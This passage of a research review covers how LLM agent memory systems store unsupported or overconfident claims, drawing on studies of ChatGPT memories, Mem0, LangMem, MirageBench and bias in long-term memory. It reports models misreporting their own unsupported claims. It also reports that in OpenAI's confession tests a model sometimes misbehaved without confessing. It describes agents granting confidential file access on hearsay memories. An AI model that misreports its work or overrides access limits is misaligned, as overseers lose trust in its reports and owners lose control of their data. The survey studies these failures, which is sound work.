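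### Memories of real ChatGPT users

Under European data-protection law, people can ask OpenAI for a copy of their ChatGPT data. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analyzed the copies that 80 people donated, which contained 2,050 memories. Only 4% of these memories followed a user's explicit request to remember something.

GPT-4o rated how well the user's history supported each memory. It judged that the user had stated 77% of them directly or in other words, and that another 14% followed logically. It rated 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Two of the researchers checked 50 memories and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. GPT-4o's average rating was 3.4 out of 5 when it saw only the message that triggered the memory and 4.25 when it saw the full history.

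The combined 9% could be too high because some users had uploaded files that the judge couldn't see, so a name taken from a CV looked invented. It could also be too low because the full history included the user's older memories, which Liu and Zhao had excluded as evidence. If ChatGPT had wrongly stored that someone was a nurse, a later memory about their nursing shifts could have passed as supported.

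Dash and colleagues give more prominence to another figure, that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users wrote. This figure measures how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's text, which doesn't show that the text supports the memory. For example, a memory that the user flew to Berlin "to meet a client" would score well if the user had mentioned the flight and meeting a client separately, even if the link between them was invented. The figure rises from 47% when memories are compared with only the latest message to 84% when they are compared with the full history, but some of that rise is inevitable because a longer text contains more words.

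The boundary between the grades is also debatable. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." The judge called this memory weakly supported, but it could pass as a reasonable inference. The request would be somewhat surprising if the memory were false, because few people who dislike Nirvana ask for similar bands, though someone might when choosing music for a friend's party.

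These memories come from the feature that wrote short notes during a conversation. Such a note often restates the user's latest message, which leaves little room for error. The 9% figure therefore can't be applied to the profiles that ChatGPT now compiles in the background from many conversations.

### From a bad memory to a confident answer

An unsupported memory does the most damage when someone asks a question that the conversation can't answer. LoCoMo contains such questions, but Chhikara and colleagues left them out of their test of Mem0. *MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) included them in a study of 300 wrong answers from existing memory systems. For each wrong answer, GPT-5.2 checked the original conversation, the memory store and the retrieved memories to find the earliest step that had failed.

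When a system answered an unanswerable question, the fault lay in writing the memory in 97.7% of cases. When it got an answerable question wrong, in 63.8% of cases the right memory existed but retrieval missed it or ranked it too low. The procedure for assigning fault favours early steps by design, and the 97.7% is a share of wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how many bad memories are in a store. Counting wrong answers wouldn't measure that either, because a model sometimes makes up an answer even when the correct one is in front of it, as Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya found in *Conversational Hallucination Drift*.

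Ha and colleagues distinguish two ways an unsupported memory can arise. A system may fabricate an entry with no basis in the conversation, or it may take weak evidence and store a conclusion as fact. In their example, a user mentions that a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better, and the system stores "Ibuprofen is effective for headaches." This is true in general, but the memory is dangerous if the user has asthma, which ibuprofen can make worse, and the system has dropped the warning.

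### Which additions fit a schema

Some of the errors in Liu and Zhao's sample seem to come from general knowledge. A character named Sam says that he is still learning to draw, that he loves expressing himself through writing, and that his new phone has frustrated him lately. The memory describes drawing as a new form of self-expression for Sam, "despite occasional frustration with his progress". The model kept the frustration but gave it a more typical cause, since beginners are often frustrated with their progress. Sharon's memory has the same kind of error, since supportive friends usually support one's plans.

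No schema favours the error about Tim's violin, however, because four months of violin practice is no more typical than four months of piano. The error resembles the false pairs that GPT-4.1 accepted when familiar items had many partners, and confusion between similar passages explains it well enough.

Changes in status are harder to classify. One memory recorded something Sharon hoped to do as something she was doing. Another recorded that a man had already done body modifications, when he had done engine swaps and was only *learning about* body modifications. General knowledge could explain these changes, because people who talk at length about a project have often started it. The style of the text could also explain them, since notes about a person tend to describe what the person does, and Peters and Chin-Yee found that models drift towards the present tense when they summarize research.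 A third memory made the opposite change, describing Calvin's collaboration with the musician Frank Ocean as new although he had said he had a deal to *continue* it.

Liu and Zhao chose these cases as illustrations. In a separate experiment, they counted how often newly extracted memories changed whether an event was planned, uncertain or real. This happened in 12.0% of memories from one model and 15.8% from another. They don't report how many changes went in each direction, so the excess test has yet to be done. An experimenter could do it by counting both. If there were equal numbers of plans and activities to start with, random errors should turn activities into plans about as often as plans into activities. To test invented links, the experimenter could keep Sam's complaint about the phone and change only his experience with drawing. If knowledge about beginners produced the error, "frustration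 with his progress" should appear often when Sam has just started and seldom when he has drawn professionally for thirty years.

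## How tentative remarks become settled facts

Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy, but a model recorded that she was building one. A related error keeps the event the same but changes how certain it is. If a user says "I think Alice may be an administrator now" and the agent stores "Alice is an administrator", the conversation supports the memory's topic but not its certainty. The memory is unsupported because the hedge, the wording that marks a claim as uncertain, was part of what the user meant.

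Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested whether memory software turns tentative remarks into settled facts and what an agent does afterwards. In most of the tests, the agent controls access to a company's files. Clearance has four levels (viewer, editor, admin and owner). The agent must grant or deny each request, or escalate it if the agent can't reliably tell what clearance the person has. The agent's memory lists an employee named Alice as an admin, but she is only a viewer, so granting her anything above viewer level is a mistake.

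### One remark in three stores

Kwon gave the news that Alice had become an admin, in five different wordings, to Mem0, to LangMem and to a simple store that keeps every message word for word. One version was "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." Another mentioned it between a remark about a broken coffee machine and a goodbye. Mem0 and LangMem both turned all five into plain statements such as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", while the word-for-word store turned none of them into such statements. The choice of model for extracting memories made little difference. Kwon tried four in Mem0, and each stored at least four of the five remarks without any sign of doubt.

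The remarks Kwon describes as hedged were casual but quite certain, such as "Just confirming Alice now has admin access after the reorg". A model that condensed them without a "maybe" therefore added no confidence, but it did omit that a particular person had made the claim. Kwon's main score counted a memory as altered if it lacked a marker such as "said", "noted" or "user:". The word-for-word store puts "user:" in front of each message, so it was bound to score zero. The contrast between 100% and 0% therefore measures how often the speaker was dropped rather than how often doubt was removed.

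Of the five models that Kwon tried as the agent, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the original messages than with Mem0's version. It made no wrong grants when it read the originals, while the other four made as many with either version.

Tests with real hedges gave mixed results. Zep, which stores facts as a network of linked people and things, received remarks about 12 people. It never stored "probably an admin" as a flat fact, but it stored 11 of 12 rumours that way. It also kept the original messages. In *FACTWASH* (2026), Kwon gave Mem0 ten pieces of hedged hearsay. Two produced no memory, and a rule-based checker flagged five of the other eight. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 31% to 86%, and the checker also wrongly flagged one of five confident statements.

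One of the eight memories came from the remark "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg". Mem0 stored that Alice had been promoted "around late July or early August 2026", which turned the rumour into a fact and added a date that nobody had mentioned. Mem0 invented a date in two of the 13 memories it wrote in this test. In five others it only converted a word such as "yesterday" into a calendar date, which is useful if the system has the date of the conversation.

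Condensing seems to remove informal expressions of doubt more readily than formal ones. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) cites a comparison in which 55% of memories based on conversational hearsay lost the claim's original standing, against 7% of those based on business email. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Japanese YouTube videos. Relative to their length, summaries of the transcripts had fewer conversational hedges than the originals but more formal ones. People rarely use formal hedges when they chat with an assistant.

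### A promotion that was true once

A memory can also mislead an agent even when the original remark was correct. Kwon wrote conversations in which someone mentions early on that Alice is an admin, then the subject changes. Alice later loses the role. In four of the conversations someone mentions this, and both Mem0 and LangMem updated their memories. The agent then wrongly granted none of 16 requests.

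In four other conversations, nobody mentions the change because it happened elsewhere. Both products kept the promotion in all four. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69%) with Mem0's memories and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem's.

These memories are outdated rather than invented. No consolidation method can record a change that is missing from its input, and a word-for-word store would also have kept the old promotion. A store can, however, record how old a claim is. Kwon writes that the stored fact carries no trace of its age, but Mem0's example did include the approximate date of the promotion. LangMem's example has Alice promoted "last week", and it will still read that way in a year. The agent trusted the version with a date almost as often as the one without, so a date helps little unless the agent also considers how quickly such facts change.

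### "Probably", "reportedly" and "a user states"

Consolidation can remove both who made a remark and how unsure they were. To find out which loss affects the agent's decisions, Kwon left out the memory software and put differently worded notes directly into the prompt. The table shows the percentage of 72 requests that each model wrongly granted.

| Note about Alice | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
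|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her clearance is admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, credited to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, credited to the system of record | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| She is "probably" an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" she is an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model with a wrong-grant rate of 81% was granting access to everything that an admin may open and a viewer may not. The remaining requests were either within Alice's real clearance or beyond an admin's. Whether the claim came from a user made much difference only to Haiku's decisions, whereas expressing doubt in the sentence itself reduced wrong grants for every model. When Kwon reversed the error, so that Alice was an admin and the note called her a viewer, all three models tested wrongly denied her access, so a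 tendency to say yes can't alone explain the models' errors.

Some hedges had little effect. Four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like "Alice is an admin". In their written reasons for granting requests, GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt. Sonnet nearly always noted that the claim was unverified, but granted the request anyway. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, wrongly granted only 5% of requests across three kinds of hearsay wording, so this weakness may lessen as models improve.

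The results also depend on what the agent is deciding. In a second task, the agent approved expenses using a remembered budget that was too high. Putting "probably around" before the figure made no difference to GPT-4o-mini or Qwen and little to Sonnet or Llama. Ignoring the hedge may be reasonable here, since a probable figure may be good enough for approving a small expense, but a probable claim is a much worse basis for opening confidential files.

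For the firmness test, this means that most of these models will act on unsupported and well-sourced claims alike if the memory store states every claim without qualification. But they often become more cautious when the stored text keeps the original doubt.

### Labels and second sources

A developer might try to restore the doubt by labeling the memory "unverified". In one version of the access test, this cut Sonnet's wrong grants from 77% to 18% but had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen. With memories written by Mem0, the label reduced wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, and this time Sonnet did worst. Kwon's summary that agents ignore the label is too strong, but a developer couldn't rely on the label to prevent wrong grants.

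The label also led to unnecessary escalation. When the memory was correct, Haiku escalated 74% of the requests it should have decided itself. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but then every model escalated every request, even when the memory was right, which made the memory useless.

A second source worked much better. Kwon gave three of the models access to a staff directory that listed Alice as a viewer, and they got every decision right without escalating any, even when the memory was worded as plain fact. The directory, rather than a warning, therefore explains the result. However, the directory was always correct, and the prompt called it authoritative. An agent with such a directory hardly needs to remember anyone's clearance. For many personal memories, such as a preference for morning meetings, the user is the only second source.

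The extracting model can also record doubt from the start. When Kwon told the model to keep hedges and attributions, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on confident statements. Similarly, the prompt in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) makes the model classify each claim as direct, reported, assumed, intended or advice. The rules in *DyadMem* (2026) forbid treating the premise of a question as a fact, so "is my shoe broken?" must never become "the shoe is broken".

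A hedge that survives extraction can still be lost in later compression. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms. One put the source and degree of certainty in brackets after the claim, and the other put them on separate labeled lines, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model then had to compress eight notes, including one of these claims, into 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 30% of the labeled notes and 14% of the bracketed ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56% and 41%. A repeat on Haiku with 60 new claims gave almost the same difference, and padding the bracketed notes with extra words didn't help.

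Few products compress text so severely, and the difference was small at looser limits. The labels also worked badly when sources disagreed. If the sales team thinks the Helsinki office manages a client but the account plan lists Berlin, one line for the source and one for certainty are not enough to record the disagreement.

Kwon first ran this experiment with ten claims and found almost no difference between the formats. That small sample also wrongly suggested that the effect depended on the model family. *Manufactured Confidence* calls for the same caution because its main tests vary the wording of one claim about one invented employee. Its scenarios are artificial, some of its results rest on four conversations or five remarks, and most of its models are old or small. The paper shows that the failure can happen in widely used memory software, but it can't show how often real users encounter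 it.

### Rewriting the same memories

An agent that consolidates its memories every night may rewrite the same one many times. Liu and Zhao followed memories through repeated rounds and counted changes to when an event was recorded as happening and to whether it was recorded as planned, uncertain or real. The table gives the percentage of memories with each kind of change, for two models that did the rewriting.

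| | First extraction | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, timing | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma, planned, uncertain or real | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen, timing | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen, planned, uncertain or real | 12.0% | 92.6% |

Liu and Zhao call these trends descriptive, not causal, so the rise can't be attributed to rewriting alone. Between rounds, the memories also differed in how many passages they cited, the writing models ran with different settings, and the later rounds contained a different set of memories.

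If each round changed the status of memories at the same rate as the first extraction, and no round undid an earlier change, 58% of Gemma's memories (1 − 0.842⁵) and 47% of Qwen's (1 − 0.88⁵) would have changed status after five rounds. The actual figures are much higher. Either later rewriting introduces more errors than the first extraction, or the later memories were easier to get wrong. A memory merged from ten passages is likely to contain more plans and dates that can change than one taken from two.

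Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, ran a more controlled test, although on single sentences instead of memories. Five models rewrote scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports, and another model judged whether each version sounded more or less certain than the original. This judgment is subjective, and human raters agreed with each other only weakly. Up to 75% of the sentences changed in certainty when the models rewrote findings as newspaper reports, and 24% to 64% changed in plain paraphrases. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

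Belem and colleagues then had each model paraphrase its own output five times. With radiology sentences, the error grew. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share it made less certain stayed roughly level. With scientific findings, nearly all of the change came in the first paraphrase. Radiology reports contain about three times as many markers of uncertainty per hundred words as scientific findings do, so there are more for each paraphrase to remove.

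Larger models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7 altered fewer of the newspaper versions than Haiku (56% against 75%) but nearly as many of the radiology paraphrases (27% against 29%). Instructions to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve certainty cut the share of newspaper versions altered from 64% to 42%, averaged across the five original models. The instruction about certainty mostly evened out the direction of the errors. Lowering the temperature made these errors more common, although it reduced overgeneralization in Peters and Chin-Yee's study.

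If these errors came from general knowledge, a model should make claims sound more certain when it already believes them. Belem and colleagues tested this on the scientific findings and found no meaningful correlation between belief and added certainty. Zahraei and colleagues, by contrast, found that models often misreported claims they disagreed with. A habit of writing confidently may explain the lost hedges better than general knowledge does.

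### Passing a text along a chain

Several groups have repeated Bartlett's chain of retellings with language models in place of people. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash retell a 195-word news article about library renovations 100 times in succession. At each step, the model received only the previous version and an instruction to share the important parts.

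The text shrank to about 50 words, and about nine of the article's 26 details survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but hedges typically disappeared after one step. One such hedge was the word "likely" in a councilman's view that the budget was "likely to increase". If the text keeps the prediction but drops "likely", the reader sees no sign of doubt.

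Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the model deletes information and doesn't replace it with generic content. The falling word count supports this conclusion, but the instruction invited the model to cut. They also tracked only the original 26 details, so their count would have missed any invented ones. The experiment is therefore of limited use for the loss-of-detail test, which requires counting new claims as the old details vanish.

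In a second set of chains, certainty fell as well as rose. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and scored them from 0 to 10. The versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. The two most tentative gained 1.7 points on average, while the three most assertive lost 2.3. By this measure, a tentative remark in an agent's memory would become firmer and an assertive one milder, until both sounded moderately sure.

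How far a text drifts depends on the instruction. In *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), messages passed among 15 agents lost their meaning faster when the agents were no longer told to be as accurate as possible. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that tighter prompts and lower temperature limited the distortion when models repeatedly translated a text. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues ran 50-step chains with older models. Texts converged more strongly when the models could take inspiration from the previous version than when they had to rephrase it. An agent asked to condense its memories into "insights" has some of the same freedom.

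These experiments measured length, tone, certainty or overall meaning, none of which shows whether a text has moved closer to a stereotype. The evidence on that comes from Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), whose chains of language models had human-like biases involving gender stereotypes, threats and social information, according to a summary by Perez and colleagues. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural change, describes the human stereotype bias as a tendency to remember and pass on details that fit a stereotype more often than details that don't.

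A text can become more stereotyped as it shrinks, without anyone adding a word. Suppose an agent's notes describe a nurse who restores motorcycles and worries about the night shift. If the next rewrite drops the motorcycles, the notes will describe a more typical nurse, even though every remaining word still has a source.

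## User profiles filled in from a few facts

A model can also make notes about a nurse more typical of nurses by adding a detail it associates with them, such as a love of yoga. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how much language models add when given very little information about a person.

### Three remarks by a stranger

The benchmark MirageBench contains 150 invented people. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, such as occupation, hobbies and living situation, but the model sees only three remarks. Alex Chen, for example, works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat called Pixel that knocked over a cup of coffee. The model then carries out six requests for each person. It writes a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, plans a weekend in an unfamiliar city, chooses a $100 birthday gift,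 describes the user's home, and says what stresses the user most. It has instructions to be specific and personalized.

Twelve models took part, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to the small Qwen3-8B. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, divided their responses into 143,616 claims about the users and gave each claim one of four labels:

- Grounded claims restate a remark, such as that Alex enjoys rock climbing.
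- Reasonable claims take one common-sense step beyond a remark. A user who mentions watching anime until 4 a.m. might be a night owl.
- Stereotype claims rely on a group or an occupation, such as that a software engineer's home has a modern, functional design.
- Fabricated claims have no basis in the remarks, such as that Alex wants to meet someone with a passion for adventure.

The last two labels together correspond to the unsupported grade. The judge could see the full profile but was instructed to use it only for a separate check of whether each claim was true.

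One person labeled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels. The two agreed on the exact label for 89.8% of the claims, and on whether the claim had support for 95%. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86 for the labels and 0.90 for support. When the two disagreed about support, the person was usually stricter, rejecting 14 of the 100 claims that the judge had labeled reasonable and accepting six of the 200 that it had labeled stereotyped or fabricated. If that pattern held for all the claims, the average unsupported share would be roughly 45% by the person's standard, up from 41.6%. A second person might have judged support differently.

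### Homes, letters and gifts

Between 35.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 48.7% (Qwen3-8B) of a model's claims were unsupported. On average, 31.1% of a model's claims were fabricated and 10.5% were stereotypes. The share of unsupported claims varied more by task than by model.

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% |
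| Letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 39.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% |
| Main source of stress | 22.0% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 30.7% |
| Weekend itinerary | 26.0% | 35.3% | 10.2% | 28.5% |
| Dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% |
| Birthday gift | 40.0% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% |

When the models suggested a gift for Alex, only 27% of their claims lacked support, since a gift can follow directly from a remark, such as a chalk bag for a climber. The unsupported share rose to 58% when they described Alex's apartment. None of Alex's remarks describes it, so the models relied on Alex's occupation or added details such as warm lighting and a few plants. Letters of recommendation contained few stereotypes but the most fabrication. Such letters usually list achievements, so the models invented some, such as having "mentored junior colleagues".

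Sun and colleagues conclude that models mostly invent rather than stereotype, but their stereotype label covers only associations with a group or an occupation, which is narrower than a schema. Many of the fabricated claims also fit a schema, since comfortable seating is typical of homes and praise for leadership is typical of recommendation letters. The 10.5% is therefore a low estimate of the share of claims that came from general knowledge.

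### People who defy a stereotype

The 150 people fall into three groups of 50. One group fits common stereotypes, another defies them, and the third is neutral. Derek Park, in the second group, is a kindergarten teacher who knits and has just deadlifted 500 pounds.

| People | Stereotype claims | Fabricated claims | All unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a stereotype | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
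| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Defy a stereotype | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

All 12 models made fewer unsupported claims about people who defy a stereotype than about people who fit one. The gap ranged from 4.0 points for GPT-5.4 nano to 10.5 for Gemini 3 Flash. About two-thirds of the overall 7.8-point gap comes from stereotype claims. This is consistent with models guessing from a person's occupation, and doing so less when the person's other remarks don't fit the stereotype.

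The neutral group complicates this explanation, because its rate is almost as high as the rate for people who fit a stereotype. Fitting a stereotype therefore seems to raise the rate only a little, while unusual remarks seem to lower it. One possible reason is that an unusual detail, such as a 500-pound deadlift, gives the model more to write about. The model would then make more grounded claims, and the unsupported share would fall even if it made just as many unsupported ones. Even for people who defy a stereotype, 37% of claims were unsupported, so most of the unsupported claims don't depend on whether the person is typical.

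The excess test needs a tighter comparison between conversations that match except for the detail that suggests the schema. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) came close to this in *Reading Between the Prompts*, using three small open models. Their simulated users asked for advice in fixed sentences where only the foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits changed, so one user might often eat bread and another miso soup. The researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to identify from a model's internal activity which group the model associates with the user.

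For Gemma 2 9B, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of the conversations with stereotypically Asian items and 7.4% of the neutral ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The stereotype could also affect what the model wrote. When the user asked Llama after one such conversation for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", the story featured Korean street food and K-pop. Even when users stated their gender, the probe indicated that Llama had it wrong up to 38.6% of the time if they then discussed interests associated with another gender. These results show that a stereotyped detail can cause the guess, although the probe detects internal associations rather than saved memories.

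### Profiles and averages

A short profile might encourage such guesses more than a conversation does. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,000 real respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. Seven models answered 55 of the survey's questions after reading either a respondent's demographic profile, with details such as age, education and occupation, or a simulated conversation with someone who had that profile.

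In 80.8% of cases, GPT-5.1's answers with the profile were closer to the demographic group's median answers than the respondent's own answers were. With the conversation, this fell to 32.4%. The figure was about 50% when Zhong and colleagues replaced the model's answers with another group member's. They suggest that agents should keep individual history rather than demographic labels.

Less typical answers weren't more accurate, though. The average correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and the respondent's own was 0.61 with the profile, 0.54 or 0.57 with a conversation (depending on its topic), and 0.58 with no information about the respondent. A model wrote the conversations from the same demographic profiles, so they probably contained little about the respondent's real opinions. If a profile is the only evidence, an answer near the group average is the best prediction, just as a faded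 memory of an object's size should lean towards the normal size for that object. But an agent makes an error if it stores the prediction as the person's own view.

In a preliminary test, adding statements about values as "agent memory" alongside the profile raised GPT-5.1's rate from 81.4% to 93.3%. The test doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the profile stayed in the prompt and the added values were related to demographics.

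### Writing for a user and remembering a user

An obvious objection to MirageBench is that it measures imaginative writing instead of memory. Someone who asks an assistant to describe a home it has never seen is asking for a guess. An assistant can't write a convincing letter of recommendation from remarks about climbing and a cat without inventing details, and the request says "Make it convincing". The judge also labeled "The user is planning a weekend trip" as fabricated when the user had just asked for a weekend itinerary. Sun and colleagues accept that their rate is an upper bound for such tasks. None of the claims in the six tasks entered a memory store.

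They also asked the models to list every reasonable inference from the three remarks, say whether each item was stated or inferred, and explain why. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these answers incorrect. This suggests that the models can avoid unsupported inferences when asked for inferences rather than a finished piece of writing. Neplenbroek and colleagues report a similar contrast for the three models in the stereotype experiment, which named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers when users asked outright for their own race, gender, age or social class.

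The average gap of 38.6 points that Sun and colleagues report in MirageBench doesn't show how much the direct question reduced guessing. They subtract one rate from the other, but in the judge's instructions, "incorrect" refers to a claim's accuracy against the hidden profile, not to its support. The claim that Alex lives in a modern apartment could be unsupported without being incorrect. Measuring the effect on guessing would require the judge to apply the same four labels to both kinds of answer.

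Memory systems make both kinds of request. Mem0's extraction step resembles the direct question, while a prose profile or a request for "insights" is closer to the writing tasks. Details invented in a writing task can also enter memory later, because the finished letter stays in the transcript. Like the distractors in HaluMem, "mentored junior colleagues" could then be stored as a fact about Alex.

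### Eight rounds of notes

A small pilot in MirageBench tested models that kept a structured memory about a person. The models began with three facts, received one new message in each of eight rounds, and updated the memory every time. It had separate fields for observations, preferences, personality traits, demographics and predictions. By the last round, GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 125 inferred attributes, up from 18.5 after the first. Claude Opus 4.6 had 104.5, and GPT-5.4 nano had 15.

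The five models whose memories grew fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of their entries per round. Sun and colleagues found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because a later message contradicted it. In their example, GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the seventh, when the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4 nano removed 70% to 82% of their entries per round, but those figures may include entries that the models only reworded.

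The pilot used only two people, and the prompt told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The memory also had a field for predictions, which makes guesses more likely. Nobody classified the entries by how well the messages supported them, so the 125 inferred attributes can't all be counted as unsupported. The differences between models are more informative than the totals because all the models had the same prompt. GPT-5.5 added about 15 inferences for every message, and it's hard to see how one casual message could support that many.

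Real histories contain much more evidence. Monteiro and colleagues found that users rated 77.2% of the inferences drawn from their own ChatGPT histories as accurate, though one inference described a single request as a habit.

### Prejudices that arrive in the user's messages

A stored generalization can also affect decisions about other people. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six models with memory from Mem0, LangMem or Letta answered 100 exam questions from a simulated user. Another model wrapped up to 30% of the questions in stories that contained a prejudice. In one type of story, an older employee fails with a new tool and a younger colleague solves the problem immediately. After every 20 questions, the researchers tested the agents on decisions about people who differed only in one attribute, such as race or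 income. They saved nothing from these tests to the agents' memories.

The agents gave each person a score from 0 to 100. With *K* groups, average group scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ and an overall mean *m*, the measure of bias was

spread = √{[(*s*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*s*ₖ − *m*)²] / *K*}

Before reading any of the stories, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave people with high, middle and low incomes average scores of about 90, 54 and 49. The spread of these scores, measured by standard deviation, was about 18 points, where zero would mean equal treatment. After 80 questions, 30% of which contained prejudice, the model's average spread across nine kinds of bias had risen by 5.7 points with Mem0, 2.3 with LangMem and 1.7 with Letta. The spread for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed, even at high rates of prejudice.

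The prejudice in these memories came from messages that the agent read, so they don't resemble false recall. The spread of bias to other topics is more relevant. When Ma and colleagues introduced only one kind of prejudice, another kind increased in 70.19% of the combinations they tested. For example, agents that read stories about unreliable poor people often gave racial minorities lower scores in hiring tasks. These agents had read nothing about those minorities, so they may have drawn on associations from training. However, random changes would produce an increase in about half of the combinations, and stories about age often reduced other biases.

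A fixed instruction to ignore prejudice hardly helped DeepSeek with LangMem. A separate model that inspected memories and attached a warning naming the bias worked better. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the inspector, the warnings cut the rise by 43% to 55%, but with the small Llama 3.2 3B they made the rise slightly larger for two of the three memory products.

### A model's report on its own guesses

Having each model check its own claims would cost less than using a judge, but the two methods gave different results in MirageBench. MirageBench had the models reread each of their responses beside the three remarks and apply the same four labels. Qwen3-8B labeled 13.0% of its claims unsupported, the lowest rate of any model, but the judge put its rate at 48.7%, the highest. Kimi K2.5 labeled 58.2% of its claims unsupported, while the judge put its rate at 43.1%.

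The reports were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. When one response had an unsupported share above the model's median and the other had a share below it, the model's own reports ranked the two correctly 58% of the time for Qwen3-8B and up to 83% for Qwen3.6 Plus, where guessing would give 50%. Nine of the 12 models reached about 75% or more. A developer could use these reports to decide which responses to inspect first, but the test compared whole responses, so it doesn't show that a model can identify the unsupported claims within them.

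The difference probably comes from how strictly each model judges its own inferences. A lenient model rates nearly all of them as reasonable, while a strict one flags many. Each can still flag more problems in its worse responses, just as a lenient and a harsh teacher can rank the same essays in the same order. Comparing the number of flagged problems across models would mainly show which model is stricter.

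Sun and colleagues also say that the models that report the fewest unsupported claims tend to make the most. The rank correlation between the two rates is −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. With 12 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. Without the two models that underreported most, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, the correlation shrinks to −0.33. The models and the judge also counted claims differently. GPT-5.5 listed about 34 per response, while the judge found 12. The safer conclusion is that self-reports don't show which model guesses least.

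Even within one model, the result depends on what the model has to report. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), models from four open families answered factual questions and said how confident they were. They reported more confidence in their fabrications than in their correct answers, and their confidence ranked a correct answer above a fabrication only 28% to 36% of the time. One likely reason for the difference from MirageBench is that the models there had the evidence in front of them and only needed to compare each claim with three remarks. An agent that audits its memories after deleting the conversations would lack that evidence, so its task would be closer to answering the factual questions.

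Training may improve self-reports. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to add a confession after its main output, and rewarding the confession only for honesty about that output. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. But the confession covers whether the model followed its instructions, and a model told to be "specific and personalized" could invent Alex's apartment without breaking any of them.

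## False rules that agents draw from their own task runs

Agents also write down lessons about their work, such as which strategy solves a certain kind of puzzle. These lessons are easier to test than memories about users, because a bad lesson can make the agent do worse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using grid puzzles, household chores in a text-based game, simulated online shopping and several other tasks.

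### From solved puzzles to failed ones

The puzzles follow the format of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change, and has to find the rule that connects them. Zhang and colleagues generated their puzzles by combining six ways of choosing shapes, such as taking the largest one or those inside a frame, with seven ways of changing them, such as recolouring or mirroring. They could therefore compare the known rule behind every puzzle with what the model wrote down.

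They started with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without a memory. The model went through these one at a time, with the correct solutions available, and updated a written store of strategies after each puzzle. After ten rounds it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%) with those strategies in its prompt. When it wrote the strategies from all 19 puzzles at once, it still solved at least 18. (The abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles the model failed, while the main text gives 54% as the share it solved. Only the second is close to the 52.6% in the figure.)

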